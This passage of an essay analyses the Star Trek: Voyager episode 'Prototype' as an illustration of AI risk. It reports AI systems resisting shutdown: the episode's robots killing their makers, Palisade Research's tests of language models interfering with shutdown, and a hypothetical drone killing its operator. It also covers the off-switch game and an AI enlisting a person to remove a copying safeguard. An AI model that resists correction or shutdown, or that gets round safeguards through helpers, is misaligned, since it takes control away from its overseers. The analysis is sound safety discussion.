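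Another reader at Reactor complained instead that the twist removes the episode's original dilemma. Torres and Janeway both have reasonable positions on whether to help the robots, but once the robots turn out to be villains, one of the two officers is simply correct. This is a fair criticism of how the episode handles that argument, but it misses the second dilemma the twist creates, which is whether Torres should kill a newborn robot because of what others would do with it.

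Biller handled a similar problem quite differently in "Tuvix", later in the same season. A transporter accident merges Tuvok and Neelix into a new man who wants to live, and Janeway has to decide whether to destroy him to get the other two back. Biller told *Cinefantastique* that he wanted viewers to be unsure what was right and that there "isn't an answer". The Doctor speaks for the new man by refusing to perform the procedure, but no character speaks for the prototype in the earlier episode.

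A third Reactor reader wondered whether Star Trek's usual answer would have been to let the robots reproduce, because caring for "children" and planning for a future might change their view of war. The suggestion is attractive, and nobody in the episode tries anything like it, but 3947 welcomes the prototype as a way to win the war.

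## The episode as an illustration of AI risk

### Who has used it this way

Few people have used "Prototype" as a warning about real AI, and nearly all of them are fans categorizing stories. Theme Ontology's *Prototype* entry ranks "autonomous weapons system killing everyone" above "AI risk to civilization", among the episode's seven most central themes. Its only explanation is a single line about the mechanical men turning on their makers. Contributors to TV Tropes file the episode under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", their label for artificial minds that turn on people, and "Gone Horribly Right", for inventions that do their job too well.

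In 2023 Rob Lloyd and Kevin Yank discussed "Prototype" on *Evil computers & AIs*, an episode of the podcast Subspace Radio about hostile machines in Star Trek. Lloyd said "Let's get topical" as they chose the subject, but they discussed "Prototype" only as a story. Lloyd advised anyone who finds a robot drifting in space to "put it back," and Yank compared the mismatched power modules to copy protection.

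AI researchers have made little use of the episode. The only known use is in *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a test of robot ethics built from 824 works of science fiction and popular science. The researchers had a language model list works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly, recall the decisions in each, and turn those decisions into questions with good and bad answers. "Prototype" is number 428 on the list, which dates it a year late. The model compiled the list from memory, so the entry shows only that the model had some record of the episode, not that any researcher thought it important.

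AI specialists who love Star Trek seem to cite other episodes. On Women at Warp's *This Unit Must Survive (Trek and AI)*, a 2021 podcast, Rumman Chowdhury, who then led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, discussed many of Star Trek's artificial minds with the hosts. They covered "Dreadnought", about Torres's talking missile, but not "Prototype". Chowdhury used "The Ultimate Computer", whose machine cannot tell friends from enemies, to explain autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Chowdhury also likened that machine to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that kills everyone because people get in the way of making paperclips. "Prototype" would have illustrated both ideas at least as well.

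### Three explanations of the killing

3947's brief account of why the units killed the Builders contains three different explanations. The first is that the units had the goal of winning the war, and the peace the Builders now wanted would have prevented that. The second is self-protection, since the Builders meant to switch the units off. The third depends on the meaning of "enemy". If the word covered anyone who acted against the units, it covered the Builders as soon as they tried to stop them.

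TV Tropes gives three explanations for why the robots killed the Builders, each in a separate entry. In the "Exact Words" entry, the robots are removing an impediment to victory. In an entry on Asimov's laws, they kill to continue their own existence, and in the third entry, the Builders become an enemy by trying to shut them down.

It matters which explanation is right because each calls for a different fix. If the robots killed the Builders because the war was unfinished, the Builders should have counted peace as one way to complete the robots' goal. If the robots were protecting themselves, the Builders needed robots that put no value on staying switched on. If the definition of "enemy" was too loose, the Builders needed a permanent exemption for themselves that the robots could not revise.

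Self-protection alone does not explain the robots' behavior well. With the Builders dead, nobody was left to switch the robots off, and neither army could replace its losses. Robots that cared mainly about survival would have stopped fighting each other, but these continued for what may have been more than a century.

There is better evidence that the robots defined "enemy" loosely. 3947 agrees that the crippled *Voyager* is no longer a threat, but the Pralor ship keeps firing because Janeway is now an enemy. A contributor to TV Tropes' *YMMV* page, which collects subjective reactions, wondered whether the units would shut down or find somebody else to fight if one side ever won, given how quickly they can redefine who an enemy is.

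However, the robots stop firing as soon as Torres agrees to build the prototype. The rule that enemies must be destroyed does not hold when sparing them helps to win the war. The most likely reading is therefore that victory was the robots' main goal, that the loose definition of an enemy let the Builders become targets, and that survival mattered because the robots had to survive to win.

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a Brookings commentary on AI policy, distinguishes two of these motives using better-known machines. HAL 9000 kills because it follows the logic of its mission, and Skynet kills to preserve itself. The commentary is mainly about the danger of obedient machines, and argues that AI systems already cause harm by optimising exactly as instructed. 3947 belongs with HAL in this division, although HAL also has to protect itself to complete its mission.

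The motives are easy to confuse. The language model used for SciFi-Benchmark wrote that Skynet launches its missiles in *The Terminator* to preserve the future of the planet. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that Skynet actually attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

A machine can resist being switched off without fearing death. Steve Omohundro made the standard argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it is still running, so a system that can foresee a shutdown and prevent it has a reason to do so. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't win games while it is off. Researchers call this motive instrumental self-preservation, because the system seeks survival only as a means to another goal.

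The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, knows that people may shut it down, and has some means of stopping them. Its goal must also require it to keep running, which rules out a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off.

Since the pressure comes from the goal, one proposal is to change the goal. Wilbin, introducing an interview with the AI safety researcher Max Harms, describes a plan to train an AI whose sole objective is to defer to human control. Developers would reward it for behaviour such as willingness to shut itself down, and would give it no separate aim of doing good or avoiding harm. Harms objects that earlier approaches treated deference as a limit on other goals, which gave the AI reasons to get round it. The Builders' robots are an extreme case, since their goal was to win a war and, as far as the episode reveals, nothing in them favoured stopping.

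An exception can also make a rule unsafe. In SciFi-Benchmark, a model wrote rules of conduct based on stories it recalled. One rule, from *R.U.R.*, was "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Sermanet and colleagues cite it as an example of how stories about conflict skew the rules, and they built a process for amending such rules. If the rule had protected the Builders instead of humans, the units could have followed it and still, in self-defense, killed everyone who came to switch them off.

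### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) what would make a robot leave its own off switch alone. Their robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The answer depends on how sure the robot is that its action is worth taking.

Suppose a Pralor unit is certain that fighting on is worth 10 and being off is worth 0. If it knows that the Builders are about to switch it off, it resists, because 10 is better than 0. Since it is already certain of the war's value, it doesn't reconsider that value when ordered to shut down, and concludes only that the Builders are making a mistake.

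Now suppose the unit thinks fighting is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, and believes the Builders know which. If it fights on regardless, it expects half of 10 plus half of −20, which is −5. If it lets the Builders decide, they will allow it to fight in the good case, for 10, and switch it off in the bad case, for 0. The average is +5, so it defers to them.

| What the unit does | Certain of +10; Builders about to switch it off | Unsure between +10 and −20; Builders know which |
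|---|---|---|
| Fights on | 10 | −5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the Builders decide | 0 | 5 |

The unsure unit gains from deferring because the Builders know something it doesn't. In general, if people always choose correctly and asking them has no drawbacks, a robot can never expect to do worse by letting them decide than by deciding alone.

Those are large assumptions. If the Builders choose wrongly with probability *e*, the value of deferring falls from 5 to 5 − 15*e*. If they are wrong more than a third of the time, the unit does better to switch itself off, which is at least harmless. A unit that leans towards war is more dangerous. If it thinks fighting is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10, it expects 5 from fighting on and 10 − 15*e* from deferring. It would therefore override the Builders if it believed they were wrong more than a third of the time.

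The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what people value but is uncertain what that is. Such a robot would treat a peace treaty as strong evidence that the war had become harmful, and a shutdown order as conclusive evidence. 3947 knows about the treaty but doesn't see it as a reason to stop.

Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the incentive to defer may vanish if programmers make mistakes when they set up the robot's uncertainty. For example, the Builders might have allowed for the war being worth +10 or +2, but not for it being harmful. The unit would then be uncertain but still have no reason to obey an order to shut down, because fighting would be better than being off in every case it allowed for. People who build a system in wartime could easily make this mistake, since they may well forget that winning could stop mattering.

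### Shutdown tests on real models

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. Each model worked through a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted how often the models interfered with the shutdown.

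OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow it. In a larger version of the study, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction. The rates differed greatly between models and changed with the wording. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules.

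Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation, that the models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown without being told clearly which came first. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. In response, Palisade tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. It also found that mentioning the model's own survival affected the results.

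The tests give good evidence that a model may put an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown, but much weaker evidence that any model wanted to survive. The evidence about why the robots killed the Builders is roughly similar, with more support for their putting the war first than for a wish to survive. If Rajamanoharan and Nanda's account applied to the robots, one clear sentence telling them to put a shutdown ahead of the war might have saved two peoples. However, only a few maths problems were at stake in the tests, and newer models have replaced the ones Palisade used.

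Sermanet and colleagues got a more reassuring result from a different kind of test. They wrote questions about an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible, and added an owner who insists that humanity will die out without more paperclips. The model still chose modest production over seizing the world's economy. They concluded that current models do not "trivially misinterpret human directives", but accepted that the paperclip scenario remains possible. However, their model was picking from a list of answers, while Palisade's models were carrying out a task, so a model could easily do well on Sermanet's test and badly on Palisade's.

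### The drone story of 2023

The closest parallel to "Prototype" in recent public debate is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a London conference in May 2023. In the version quoted in PJ Media's *Surprised by Peril* (2023), a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes refused it permission to fire. The drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". PJ Media called this a classic case of "perverse instantiation", achieving a goal in a way that the person who set it never wanted.

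No such simulation took place. Hamilton soon explained that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied running a test like this.

Like the episode, the drone story shows that the idea is coherent but is not evidence that it happens. The drone story isolates the unfinished goal more cleanly, because the drone never has to decide that its operator is an enemy. Hamilton also added a second stage, in which the drone loses points for killing the operator and so destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders. If the robots had been permanently forbidden to hurt the Builders, they might similarly have wrecked whatever the Builders were using to switch them off.

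Chowdhury gave a smaller-scale example on Women at Warp. An AI playing a cooperative war game would kill everyone in the room, including its own team, because that was the best way to win. Its designers had chosen what it should maximise but left out the rule against killing teammates, which any human player would take for granted.

### Where the comparison misleads

The Builders programmed their robots, and 3947 can state the instruction that led the robots to kill them. Developers of current AI systems mostly train them, adjusting a very large set of numbers until the system behaves as they want, so there may be no line of code defining "enemy" that anyone could find and correct. Some robots now work this way too. According to the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, the systems moving into hospitals and homes run on models like those behind chatbots. If someone tells such a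 robot to clean up a spill, it works out what the person wants and makes a plan on the spot. It is less likely than 3947 to cause a disaster by taking an order too literally, but its makers are also less able to predict what it will do.

The prototype is misleading in the same way. It wakes up blank and asks for programming, so Torres has a moment when the robot exists but doesn't yet have its dangerous programming. There is no such moment with a trained model, because its abilities and habits develop together.

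The army of silver robots is another distraction from the risk. The models in Palisade's tests had no bodies and didn't need them to interfere with a shutdown. A robot army is also easy to notice, while a program working against its operators may look just like one doing its job.

The plot also relies on a convenient coincidence: two peoples at war, presumably working in secret from each other, built robots that failed in exactly the same way. The models Palisade tested differed widely even on an identical task. The coincidence is still more plausible than it looks, since companies that use similar training methods and data could share a weakness. If one people's robots had obeyed the shutdown, the plot would have had to address whether they could have protected the Builders from the other robots.

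### Copying and the helpful stranger

The episode handles the question of copying better. The limit in the power module still kept the robots from building more of themselves after the Builders had lost control, because it did not depend on anyone's obedience. AI safety researchers look for safeguards that likewise keep working when a system stops cooperating. Copying is harder to limit in software than in robots, because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run as many copies as their hardware allows. A comparable limit would have to restrict access to the files or the chips.

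The limit in the episode fails only because Torres, an outsider, removes it after hearing part of the story from the robots that want it gone. An AI system that couldn't get around a safeguard by itself might likewise look for a person who could, and someone who saw the safeguard as a defect would be the easiest to persuade. G.K. Chesterton advised leaving a fence standing until you know why somebody put it up, but Torres doesn't ask herself why the limit was there until the prototype is awake.
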